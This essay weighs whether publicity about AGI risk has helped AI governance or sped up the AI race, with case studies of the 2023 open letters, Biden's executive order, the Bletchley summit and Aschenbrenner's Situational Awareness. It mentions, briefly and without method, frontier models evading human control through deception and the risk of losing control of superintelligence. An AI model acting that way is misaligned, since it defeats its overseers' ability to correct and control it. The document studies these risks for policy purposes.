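# Publicity about AGI: does it help AI governance more than it speeds the AI race?

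## Two effects of the same publicity

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Several companies are trying to build it, and many people inside and outside those companies think it could end in catastrophe. People who want governments to act on that danger disagree about how much to publicise it. A minister who is told that AGI could arrive within a few years and do irreversible harm may conclude that the government has to stop it, but may also conclude that the country has to get it first. Supporters of publicity hope it will lead to laws and treaties, while critics expect it to speed up the race. Landau-Taylor (2025) argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that activists who fear AI have so far only sped up its development.

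The minister might also do nothing. According to the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, talk of AGI makes its arrival seem inevitable, as though another company will build it if one fails. This gives governments an excuse not to regulate the AI that already affects their citizens.

### Terms

People use "AGI" loosely. Landau-Taylor notes that it can mean a nearly omniscient machine, software that could replace most office workers, or a chatbot that rarely makes things up. This matters because a minister who pictures the chatbot has little reason to fear AGI or to want it badly. Superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability.

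Racing means developing AI faster, or with less care, because a rival might get there first. Rapid growth alone is not racing, since a company that builds a data centre to meet customer demand might have built it even without rivals.

Salience is how much people think about an issue and how much it affects their votes or decisions, regardless of which side they take. Public salience is salience among voters, and elite salience is salience among officials, legislators, executives and investors. Elite salience can be high while public salience is low. For example, a few security officials can be preoccupied with AGI in a year when hardly any voter mentions it.

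A large majority in a poll is therefore not salience. The standard model of voting makes the difference exact. In the simple linear form of the model that Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, sets out, a voter's satisfaction U with a politician is

U = a + B × Σ bⱼ |Sⱼ − Qⱼ| + u

Sⱼ is the voter's position on issue j, Qⱼ is the politician's position, and bⱼ is the weight the voter gives that issue. B is negative, so the politician loses support as their position gets further from the voter's. The term a is a constant, and u covers everything else. The weights add up to one, so AI can gain weight only if some other issue loses it.

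A poll that asks whether the government should restrain AI measures S but gives almost no information about b. If four in five voters want strict rules but give AI almost no weight when they vote, a legislator can reject the rules and lose almost no votes. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported such a gap among 3,008 registered US voters. 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, while 6% put AI among their top two issues.

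Measuring b is hard. Pollsters usually ask people to name the most important problem facing the country. Wlezien objects that the answers mix up how much an issue matters to people with how badly they think things are going, and that each person names only the issue where the product of the two is largest. AI could rise in such a ranking because a war had ended or prices had settled, even if nobody cared more about AI than before. Asking for the most important "issue" instead of "problem" barely helps. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found the two sets of answers strikingly similar and concluded that a good measure of importance was still missing.

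### Attention as a hazard

The worry about publicity is older than the current race. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". One type, which he calls an attention hazard, arises when the "mere drawing of attention" to an especially powerful idea or piece of data makes harm more likely, even though anyone could already have looked it up.

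Bostrom's example is defence against viral attacks. An adversary who wants to do harm must search among countless ways to do it. If the defenders focus their public discussion on viruses, they signal that viruses are more promising than, say, conventional explosives, even though no secret has leaked. The better the defenders are at identifying their own worst weaknesses, the more their discussion helps the adversary.

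The idea of AGI was public long before 2023, so if warnings about it did any harm, they did it mostly by drawing attention to AGI as a technology worth pursuing. A government with a research budget has to choose among fusion, quantum computing, biotechnology and many other fields. It can choose much faster when many eminent people are calling AGI the most consequential technology in history.

Bostrom's account fits AGI publicity imperfectly. His adversary wants to hurt someone, while a government that races may only want to protect itself. His paper does allow for that case as a competitiveness hazard, where one party's information harms another without ill will. A harder problem is that his definition covers only true information. If the warnings about AGI turned out to be exaggerated, they would fall outside it, yet they could set off the same race.

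The concept also does not settle whether to keep quiet, because Bostrom catalogued harms without trying to weigh them against the benefits of discussion. He also warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the concealment infers that the idea is valuable. Some strategists worried about AGI did favor silence, and *AGI Timelines in Governance* includes avoiding publicity about AGI risk in its table of promising strategies. That advice made more sense when few officials had heard of AGI. By January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying publicly that the company knew how to build it, and safety advocates could not undo that publicity by staying quiet.

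### From attention to an enforced law

The first step in the case for publicity is that it puts AGI on the political agenda. Legislatures pass few bills and ministers can attend to few problems, so officials who have never thought about AGI will not draft a law about it.

Next, somebody has to accept the drawbacks of regulation. Rules that bind the developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, may delay products and anger large employers. They also expose a government to the charge of helping foreign competitors. The companies lobby throughout, and lobbying is easiest for them under what the political scientist Pepper Culpepper calls quiet politics, in which organised interests and officials settle policy while voters pay little attention. Public attention is supposed to make it politically riskier for officials to give in to the companies.

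The resulting law has to address the danger that prompted it. A government that fears losing control of AI can easily pass a law about deepfakes instead. The law also has to be enforced by inspectors who have staff, access to the companies and the power to punish, and who keep working after the news coverage fades.

A national law needs only one convinced government, but a treaty needs at least two, and for AGI the two that matter most are in Washington and Beijing. If the leaders of one country believe that AGI would give whoever builds it a decisive advantage, and that the builder could control it, they will want to race whatever the other side does, to win if it stops and to avoid losing if it doesn't. The other government can work this out, so it has no reason to trust a promise of restraint.

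Suppose instead that both governments believe an AGI built in a hurry could destroy the country that built it. Each would then prefer that both stop, and would keep to an agreement as long as it could check that the other was doing the same. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It requires both governments to be alarmed. If only one is, it can hold back alone, at some risk, or propose a treaty that the other may well see as a trick to keep it behind.

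Two governments convinced that AGI needs international control would still have to invent much of the system for it. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) argues that traditional arms control suits AGI badly and proposes new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

For domestic law, the weakest link is the step from getting AI on the agenda to passing rules that the industry opposes. Overruling an industry is politically riskier than holding a hearing, and it is not clear that voters reward it. Leeper and Robison (2020), in *More Important, but for What Exactly?*, concluded that the importance people say they attach to an issue plays an "insignificant role" in how they vote. If the same is true of AI, even voters who call it a top concern pose little threat to a legislator who sides with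 the companies. Politicians may still respond. According to the political science site Good Authority, strategists evidently believe that it is useful to know what voters prioritise, and a legislator who fears a backlash may act even if none would have come. Some legislators also act from conviction, which requires the issue to be salient to elites but not to voters.

The claim that publicity leads to binding AI laws would fail if legislators voted the same way on AI whether or not it had become an important issue to their constituents, or if lobbying removed the binding parts of bills regardless of how much public debate there was. Strong laws that passed with little public attention would also weaken the case for publicity, since they would suggest that governance can manage without it. A treaty requires persuading a rival government, and this is the step where publicity is most likely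 to fail. The clearest evidence of that failure would be a rival government that hears and understands the warnings but still treats them as a ploy.

### From attention to a faster race

In the Cold Takes post *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes how publicity can lead to racing. He argues that people won't care about the danger of building AI hastily until they accept that AI could be enormously powerful, so a speaker has to start with the power. But the power is easier to understand than the danger, and listeners who take in only that part rush to make sure the right people build AI first. Karnofsky calls this the "competition" frame, and contrasts it with a "caution" frame in which a careless race could leave everybody worse off. He worries most about national security officials, who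 in his view focus on staying ahead of other countries and are less interested in dangers that threaten all countries at once.

Karnofsky says he has seen this happen in several significant instances, but he gives no examples. He rejects the stronger conclusion that raising awareness had done more harm than good by the time he wrote. He wants advocates to explain instead how AI could turn on the people who build it, because that danger gives nobody a reason to hurry.

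For publicity to speed the race, leaders must also come to believe that AGI would give whoever builds it first a decisive advantage. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and a co-author, defines "AGI Racing" as the view that major actors, especially powerful nations, serve their own interest by accelerating to build AGI before competitors can. The paper argues that this view underestimates the risks, overestimates what the winner would gain and neglects the alternatives. If leaders were persuaded, attention to AGI could grow a great deal without adding to the race.

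If leaders do believe in the prize, money and state backing follow. Landau-Taylor predicts that a US government convinced of AGI's importance would drive research for military purposes rather than regulate it to a halt. He says it has done this with every powerful technology it took seriously in the past hundred years. Biological weapons only partly fit that history, because the United States ran an offensive programme for about 25 years and then renounced it in 1969. This precedent supports his prediction about a government's first reaction, but suggests that the reaction need not be permanent. A reversal that slow would be little comfort to anyone who expects AGI within a few years.

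A faster race is expected to reduce caution, through shorter testing, looser rules, and safety staff losing arguments they used to win. The essay *AGI Hype* describes how this can happen even where fear has built support for regulation. Once governments regard AGI as a strategic asset, they give geopolitical worries priority over safety. But state backing can also make development more careful in some respects. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that private companies may be unable, without government help, to stop well-resourced states from stealing their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. A government that stepped in to protect the weights would intensify the race while reducing one of its dangers.

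The last step is the rival's response, which turns one country's hurry into a race. Bostrom describes how this could happen with weapons. If a leading country cannot keep secrets for more than about one generation of technology, bringing in new generations faster leaves its lead unchanged, and both countries reach more destructive weapons sooner. Whether AI works this way depends on how quickly methods leak or rivals rediscover them, and on whether the rival notices, believes what it sees, and has the chips and engineers to respond.

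The weakest link in this chain is an early one, between the warnings and the money. Investors and governments had other reasons to put resources into AI, above all products that people pay for. The critics' best example is OpenAI. Landau-Taylor says that warnings about superintelligence inspired the creation of OpenAI and other leading laboratories. But influencing a few founders in a small field is different from influencing investors and governments that can already see the technology working.

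The dates of decisions would help test whether publicity about AGI leads companies and governments to spend more on AI. This claim fails if they had fixed their budgets before the publicity began, or if investment rises after product launches and sales figures but stays flat after warnings. Official papers that justify the spending by ordinary industrial competition, without mentioning AGI, would also be evidence against it. The claim that a rival responds to the publicity fails if the rival's plans look the same afterward as before.

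### A record with two columns

Both chains make it easy to wrongly credit publicity with whatever came after it. Three different claims are possible: that a law or an investment followed a burst of attention, that the attention caused it, and that advocates in particular caused it, rather than a product launch, an accident or a company's own advertising. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before, and the last two depend on what would have happened without the attention or without the advocates.

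Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, doubts that advocates make much difference to whether AI gets regulated. He thinks societies tend to overregulate technologies and expects them to respond strongly to AI by default, so more advocacy would mainly lead to excessive regulation. If he is right, advocates deserve little credit for the laws. A similar argument would clear them of much of the blame for the race, since companies seeking profits hardly needed their encouragement.

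The researcher Richard Ngo uses the term "pessimization" for cases where an organisation devoted to some goal ends up causing its opposite. Ngo thinks activist groups are especially prone to it. The essay *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure* replies that ordinary mistakes explain most such cases. When judging publicity about AGI, whether anyone can identify a decision that the activists changed matters more than the label.

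The standard of proof has to be the same on both sides. Anyone who credits a campaign with a law because the law came later must also charge it with the investment boom that came later. The two sides have no common unit, either. Nobody can subtract ten billion dollars of computer chips from a reporting requirement, so any verdict on the balance depends on a judgement about how much each would change the outcome. The same record suits an open letter, a summit or a security scare:

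| | Governance gains | Added racing |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Laws, treaties, standards and agencies, with a note of whether anyone enforces them | Extra spending, state programmes, weaker rules or shorter testing, where fear of a rival was a reason |
| What does not count | Speeches, poll majorities, promises that nobody checks | Growth that paying customers would have brought anyway |
| How far publicity caused it | When drafting began, the reasons sponsors gave, what happened in similar places with less attention | When leaders fixed the budget, the reasons they gave, whether the rival changed course |

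## The 2023 open letters and the Bletchley summit

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the best-known appeal to slow down, is dated eight days later. This open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, to include every key developer, and to be imposed by governments if the companies did not agree to it quickly.

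During the pause, the laboratories would write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. The signatories also asked governments for measures including dedicated AI regulators, tracking of the most capable systems and of large computing clusters, and liability for harm. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers said they did not want a general ban on AI research or on products already on the market.

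More than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed the letter by 29 March, when Fortune (2023) reported on it. By 5 May the Future of Life Institute had counted 27,565 signatures, and the total later passed 31,000. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, signed, as did Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a few researchers at DeepMind. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, although a pause depended most on their cooperation.

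The effect on public debate was immediate. The forum post *Widening Overton Window* lists some events from that time: *Time* ran an opinion piece by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for two decades; several members of Congress spoke about the risks; and a Fox News reporter asked at a White House briefing what the president was doing about them.

On 30 May a second nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published its *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement, a single sentence of 22 words, says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wanted to make it easier for experts to admit to this fear and to see how many others shared it. The statement was also much easier for companies to sign because it contained no call to stop anything. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario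 Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did the congressman Ted Lieu and several professors at Chinese universities. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

### The executive order and the declaration

President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October. Most of it dealt with issues such as discrimination, privacy, workers and the government's own use of AI. One section used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to make companies report on their most powerful models. They had to tell the government about planned training runs, how they protected the model weights, and what their safety tests had found.

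The order applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security. Its examples were helping amateurs make biological weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The last is close to what the signatories of the two statements feared.

Until the Commerce Department set its own thresholds, companies had to report any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or 10²³ if they trained it mainly on biological sequences. They also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full capacity, such a cluster would take about twelve days to reach the main threshold for a model, so the rule covered only very large projects. The rule gave officials information but no power to stop a training run or block a release.

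Two days later the British government opened an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolved to study the risks together and to build policies suited to their national circumstances, but agreed on no limits, inspections or deadlines.

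According to the minister's report to Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (UK Parliament, 2023), seven of the companies published safety policies, and those at the summit agreed to support independent testing of their next models. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to do this testing and commissioned Bengio to lead an international scientific report on AI safety. The US government set up a similar institute inside its standards agency, NIST.

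Set against what the signatories of the pause letter had requested, the results look like this:

| Request in the pause letter | Nearest result in the order or at Bletchley | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause | None | – |
| Tracking of powerful models and large clusters | Reports to the Commerce Department | Yes, until January 2025 |
| Independent audits | Companies' agreement to outside testing | No |
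| Watermarks and other labels for synthetic content | A plan to develop labelling methods | No |
| Regulators dedicated to AI | Safety institutes that test and do research | No |
| Liability for harm | None | – |

The one binding item, Biden's executive order, lasted less than fifteen months. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, and later notified Congress in *House Document 119-28*. Neither issuing nor revoking the order required a vote in Congress. A new order from Trump restored some of its tasks in June 2026, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a focus on cybersecurity and a voluntary scheme in which companies may give the government up to 30 days to examine a model. The British institute survived and is now called the AI Security Institute, and New Zealand joined the declaration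 in October 2024.

### What the signatories and governments did next

No major laboratory paused. A year after the letter, its organiser, Aguirre, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had, if anything, sped up, with vast investments in infrastructure. By then, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed a warning about extinction from AI and continued developing it.

Musk's case looks worse, because he signed a call to stop training powerful models and then launched a company to train them. Fortune (2023) reported in July that he had acquired thousands of Nvidia processors for the venture, xAI, and that its adviser was Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. Two of xAI's co-founders also signed the extinction statement. However, eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* gives the founding date in the company's state filing as 9 March 2023, before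 the pause letter. The letter therefore cannot have given Musk the idea for the company, though his signature may have been insincere.

Much of the rest of the race also began before the 2023 statements. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023. The US government had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The letter itself described laboratories as already "locked in an out-of-control race". The publicity of 2023 may have added to spending that was already growing, but nobody has pointed to an investment that a company made because of either statement. ChatGPT's popularity with customers is enough to explain most of that spending.

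Governments are harder to judge. Biden used racing language in the first section of his 2023 order, writing that the speed of AI progress "compels the United States to lead". He also promised to attract the world's AI talent to the United States. But he defined leadership to include building safeguards, and promised to promote them with other nations, "including our competitors". In his last week in office he signed another order, on AI infrastructure, which cites the 2023 order and the country's need to stay competitive (Federal Register, 2025). That is a clearer case of a government backing the race, but it came more than a year after Bletchley. Blaming the open letters for it would require showing that they still mattered more than everything that had happened in AI since.

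Britain also spent money around the time of the summit, including £118 million on AI skills and £100 million on using AI in the life sciences. This spending was ordinary industrial and health policy, and the minister did not cite fear of a rival as a reason for it.

### Objections at the time

Some of the criticism had little to do with racing. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios (*The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, 2023) that those who wrote the letter were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Others accused the signatories of exaggerating what current models could do. Some safety researchers favoured a pause triggered by tests of a model's abilities, and feared that public pressure would make laboratories work on looking good instead of being careful. Others worried that the warnings had caught on too early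 and would look foolish if years passed without a disaster.

The researcher Jan Kulveit, who had spent the previous year explaining AI risk in the Czech media, thought that belief in AI doom and the race towards AGI feed each other. Both rest on the claim that AI will soon be enormously powerful. A person who accepts that claim, and thinks somebody is bound to build such a system, may decide that the builder should be someone who cares about the danger. Kulveit's example was Musk, whose worries about safety helped lead to the founding of OpenAI. Each impressive new model, in turn, makes catastrophe easier to imagine. Like Karnofsky, Kulveit wanted advocates to explain how people could lose control of AI, and he avoided lines such as "your kids will die".

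*The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?*, a forum post that builds on Kulveit's remark, collects seven pieces of evidence for it. One is Altman's statement that Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Another is that Yudkowsky got his *Time* article and a TED talk only after AI had made large advances. Several others are guesses about how engineers and investors might react to talk of doom, with no named person who reacted that way.

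The replies to the post included better evidence. One commenter said that DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, their first major venture investor, through the 2010 Singularity Summit, which grew out of the same circle of people worried about AI. Another accepted that OpenAI and Anthropic had sped up AI development, but asked whether there was anything else on that scale. Several thought that profit had since become a much stronger motive than anything safety advocates could say. One argued that if advocates had stayed silent, companies would still have built AGI, perhaps a little later, and nobody would have been prepared for the danger.

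Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher who supported a pause, had the same worry about governments. Like Landau-Taylor, Leake traced today's leading laboratories to the early warnings, which led many listeners to see AI as dangerous but led a few to see it as powerful and try to build it first. Leake did not think the warnings had done net harm, because they also produced the field of alignment research. But Leake worried that politicians might split in the same way, and that a government that decided to race could do far more damage than a start-up. Leake gave about 50:50 odds that campaigning for a pause was net good.

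A model in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, helps to make Leake's distinction between "dangerous" and "powerful" precise. Two states each choose whether to pause work on superintelligence or to race for it. If they are equally advanced and one is pausing, the other does better by pausing too when

C ≥ ½ × W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) − 1, where B = (1 − s)/σ

C is how bad losing control of the AI would be, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (the winner takes everything). The paper sets s, the chance that a winner who raced avoids catastrophe, at 0.85, and σ is uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

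If σ is 0.1 and W is 0.7, a state should pause once it believes that the harm from a catastrophe, C, would be about 0.8 times the value of a safe win. If W is 1, C has to be about 1.6 times that value. A warning that raises a government's estimate of C therefore helps, but if it also convinces ministers that AGI would give its owner total dominance, it raises W, and C has to be higher before they will stop. Warnings can also make superintelligence seem more achievable, which lowers σ and makes racing more attractive.

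A commenter replying to Leake contrasted nuclear weapons, which can at least deter an enemy, with engineered viruses, which would harm everyone and deter nobody. In this model, if advocates could persuade governments that superintelligence is more like a virus, they would raise C while keeping W low.

The founder of the campaign group PauseAI replied that the idea Leake wanted to contain was already mainstream, since ChatGPT was everywhere and investors had put billions into AI. The founder thought people still didn't believe a pause was possible, and that campaigning could convince them. Another commenter thought governments might even slow AI development by entering the race, because they would divide the talent and the chips. Leake responded to the claim that it was too late by saying that governments could still give AI more or less attention than they did.

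Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, expected governments to react with more fear than greed. In an interview for *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), he argued that China's Communist Party had its own reasons to restrain the country's industry, because it was terrified that a Chinese company would build a superintelligence and overthrow the Party. He thought technology lobbyists exaggerated the Chinese threat to defeat regulation. China signed the Bletchley declaration, which shows that it did not dismiss the whole discussion as a Western ploy. But the declaration required almost nothing of China, so the signature is weak evidence that it would accept a real limit.

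### How much the letters changed

Roussel and colleagues write that the experts' warnings "triggered rapid political action". Their evidence is mostly the sequence of events: the two statements, then Biden's executive order, then the Bletchley summit. They are also not neutral, since one of them, Anthony Aguirre, organised the pause letter.

The obvious rival explanation is the technology itself. Kulveit thought that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had probably done more to spread worry about AI than all earlier safety outreach. He offered no data for this impression, but people who do outreach for a living seldom have a reason to play down its effect. The letter came so soon after GPT-4 that polls can hardly separate the effects of the two. The extinction statement is easier to test. The press release that announced it cited a poll in which 61% of Americans already thought AI threatened humanity's future,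 so the statement cannot have caused that result.

Some of the laws that followed the letters had also long been in preparation. Aguirre lists the European Union's AI Act among the developments of the letter's first year, but the European Commission had proposed it in April 2021. Axios reported that regulators from Europe to China "raced to finish" AI rules after the letter, which suggests that they had already started and may have worked faster because of it. Biden's order cites steps his administration took before the letter, such as its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. He gave the speed of AI progress as the reason for urgency.

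Tegmark made a more modest claim, telling Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause. He said he had wanted people to feel safe asking whether AI should slow down, because many were anxious but afraid of being called scaremongers. He credited the letter with the public debate that followed and with hearings in the Senate. This is plausible, because a nervous official can cite a thousand experts more easily than a private hunch. Axios also judged that the letter had made it more normal to express deep fears about AI.

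The letters probably had more influence on what governments discussed than on whether they acted. After ChatGPT, governments would have done something about AI anyway. Without the letters, they might well have focused on fake images, jobs and discrimination, which already took up most of Biden's order. Instead, Britain held a summit on frontier models, and 28 countries signed a declaration about catastrophic harm and problems of control. The order's reporting rule for large models and computing clusters closely resembles a request in the pause letter, and the British government chose Bengio, who had signed both letters, to write its scientific report.

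Even here, the advocates share the credit with the companies. OpenAI and Meta were already using the term "frontier AI" to distinguish the riskiest models. The pause letter quotes an OpenAI statement that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and limits on how fast they increase computing power. Officials could have taken the idea of monitoring the largest training runs from OpenAI as easily as from its critics.

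## Situational Awareness and the proposed AGI Manhattan Project

The organisers of the 2023 open letters sought as many signatures as possible, but Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote *Situational Awareness* (2024) for a much smaller group, the people building AI and the officials who might one day take over the work. He had been on a safety team at OpenAI until the company fired him in April 2024, by his account for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document. He published the 165-page essay on 4 June. He thought that perhaps a few hundred people understood what was coming, and that the US government would soon have to take charge of it. He also had a financial interest in AGI. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essay.

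### From trend lines to a government project

Aschenbrenner's argument starts with his estimate that the computing power used to train the best models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and that better algorithms were adding as much again. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so together these trends multiply effective computing power by about ten each year, or 10,000 in four years. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high-school student. He argued that another jump of that size by 2027, helped by turning chatbots into agents that can work alone, could plausibly produce AGI.

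Kannegieter (2024) replied in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the 2027 date depended on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post from May 2026, found that most of the forecasts about technology and infrastructure in *Situational Awareness* had come true, had gained support or were on course.

Situational Awareness predicts that an intelligence explosion would follow AGI. At half an order of magnitude a year, algorithms would take ten years to become 100,000 times more efficient. Aschenbrenner thought that hundreds of millions of AGIs doing AI research could achieve this in a year or less, which would lead to superintelligence.

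He then argued that superintelligence would decide wars. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compared a lead of one to three years with the US-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in 1991. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He also expected that the leading country could destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, for example by tracking its submarines with better sensors.

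The political scientist James Fearon rejects this last claim in the Perry World House collection. Nobody could test such a strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys or keep its weapons' controls off any network. If Fearon is right, a country that wins the race to AGI still cannot safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, and a government has less reason to take risks to build it first.

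Aschenbrenner expected China to be a serious competitor because it could steal whatever American laboratories discovered and could outbuild the United States. In a decade, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the whole US has.

*IV. The Project* predicted that the government would step in. By 2027 or 2028, the leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The companies might work under contracts like those Boeing has with the Pentagon. The essay described this as a forecast, not a recommendation, but added that if the project was inevitable, "earlier seems better", which would give an official who believed the forecast a reason to start.

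### Safety, security and winning

Some of Aschenbrenner's proposals were meant to improve safety. He thought controlling superintelligence was an unsolved problem, and that developers might have to pause for six months during the intelligence explosion or give much of their computing power to safety research. He wanted an accountable chain of command because he thought a private chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the US government. He suggested that the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

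Aschenbrenner's other requests were meant to help the United States win the race to AGI. In *V. Parting Thoughts*, he ruled out a pause and called for American power production to expand rapidly, so that companies could build the largest computing clusters in the United States rather than in Middle Eastern dictatorships. He also wanted the AI labs to work with the military and intelligence agencies.

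Security served both purposes. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner asks companies to protect their model weights and their algorithmic secrets, the techniques for building better models. He estimated that stealing these secrets would be worth at least as much to China as a computing cluster ten times larger. Protecting both from a determined state would require data centres cut off from outside networks, strict vetting of staff, and approval from several people before anyone could run code. He accepted that this would slow research. A single company that slowed by 10% might lose customers to its rivals, but if all companies slowed equally, the country would keep most of its speed and stop giving away its results.

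Aschenbrenner argued that the United States needs a large lead to make AI safe. With a two-year lead, it could stop and check its systems, but with two months it would have to rush. The safety half of the plan therefore depends on a later decision. A government can spend the money and build the clusters now, then find that its lead is too small to give any of it up, or that nobody wants to.

A treaty could reduce this pressure, but Aschenbrenner found the idea "fanciful". He thought governments worried enough about AGI to take safety seriously would also realise that falling a few months behind could be permanent. Either side could break an agreement with a secret crash programme. He preferred to offer China a deal once it was clear the US would win. The US would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, in return for limits on further projects and common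 safety rules.

This is close to what critics fear about publicity, although Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion from it. In terms of Roussel and colleagues' model, he expected leaders' estimates of C, the harm from losing control, and W, the winner's advantage, to rise together. His essay pushed both up, but leaders' estimates of W need not rise as far as he thought.

### Readers among officials and investors

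The essay spread quickly. Within three weeks of its publication, Axios's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) recommended it as a useful summary of conversations among Silicon Valley's leaders, but warned that much of it was speculation. Son (2026), in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*, recalls that it became required reading in Silicon Valley. In September 2024 Ivanka Trump, whose father was running for president, recommended it on social media.

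People who write for national security officials also read *Situational Awareness*. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, cites the essay and Ivanka Trump's post in its opening pages. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by Marine Corps University, makes a similar argument, urging the "Free World" to win the AGI race while averting existential risks, but the similarity does not show that the idea came from Aschenbrenner. None of these examples identifies an official who made a different decision because of him.

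Aschenbrenner's influence on investors is easier to trace, because some of them gave him their money. By 30 September 2024, when the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) advertised a talk by him, he had founded his investment firm, with early backing from Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. The fund bet on companies that supply chips, memory, data centres and electricity. According to Son, its assets peaked at $45 billion in July 2026, then fell to about $10 billion within weeks as chip stocks dropped and lenders demanded cash. Financiers call this kind of bet the "Leopold trade", according to a New Yorker article quoted in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026). *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026) reports that in November, after a quarter in which the fund lost 65%, he was still forecasting superintelligence.

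The fund is good evidence that publicity about AGI can attract capital, but poor evidence that publicity made anyone race. The $45 billion figure can make the fund's effect look larger than it was, because the fund reportedly borrowed heavily and much of what it bought was existing shares, which does not directly finance data centres. Higher share prices do make it cheaper for companies to raise money, so the fund and its imitators may have helped the build-out a little. But they were trying to make a profit, and most would have bought the same shares even if China had no AI industry.

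### The commission's proposal

On 19 November 2024, five months after Situational Awareness, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its annual report. Congress created the bipartisan commission to advise it on relations with China, but does not have to follow its advice. The first of the report's 32 recommendations, MeriTalk reported, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners wanted Congress to let the government sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the defence secretary to give the project's supplies the highest priority rating for defence orders.

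The commissioners themselves used the word "racing", so this is an unusually clear case of officials proposing to race. Their evidence that China was racing too was thin, since all of it could be true of a country with no plan to build AGI. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the commissioners described the two countries as "neck and neck" in important technologies, with the leader varying by technology. They also wrote that China gave AI a central role in its military plans and published more AI research papers than the United States.

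One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, who advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Critics searched the commission's 793-page report for supporting evidence and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending the American programme. They compared the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the US. New intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the US had dozens. A secret Chinese programme could have existed without the commissioners finding it, but they needed better evidence to justify asking for a wartime effort.

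The critics also found technical mistakes. The commissioners referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and called OpenAI, a company, a "closed model". They defined AGI as being at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain, and also as beating the best human minds at every task. Some readers thought the critics were nitpicking, since a person can confuse product names and still be right that AGI matters. The definition is harder to excuse because it was the goal of the whole programme, and nobody could tell when that goal had been met.

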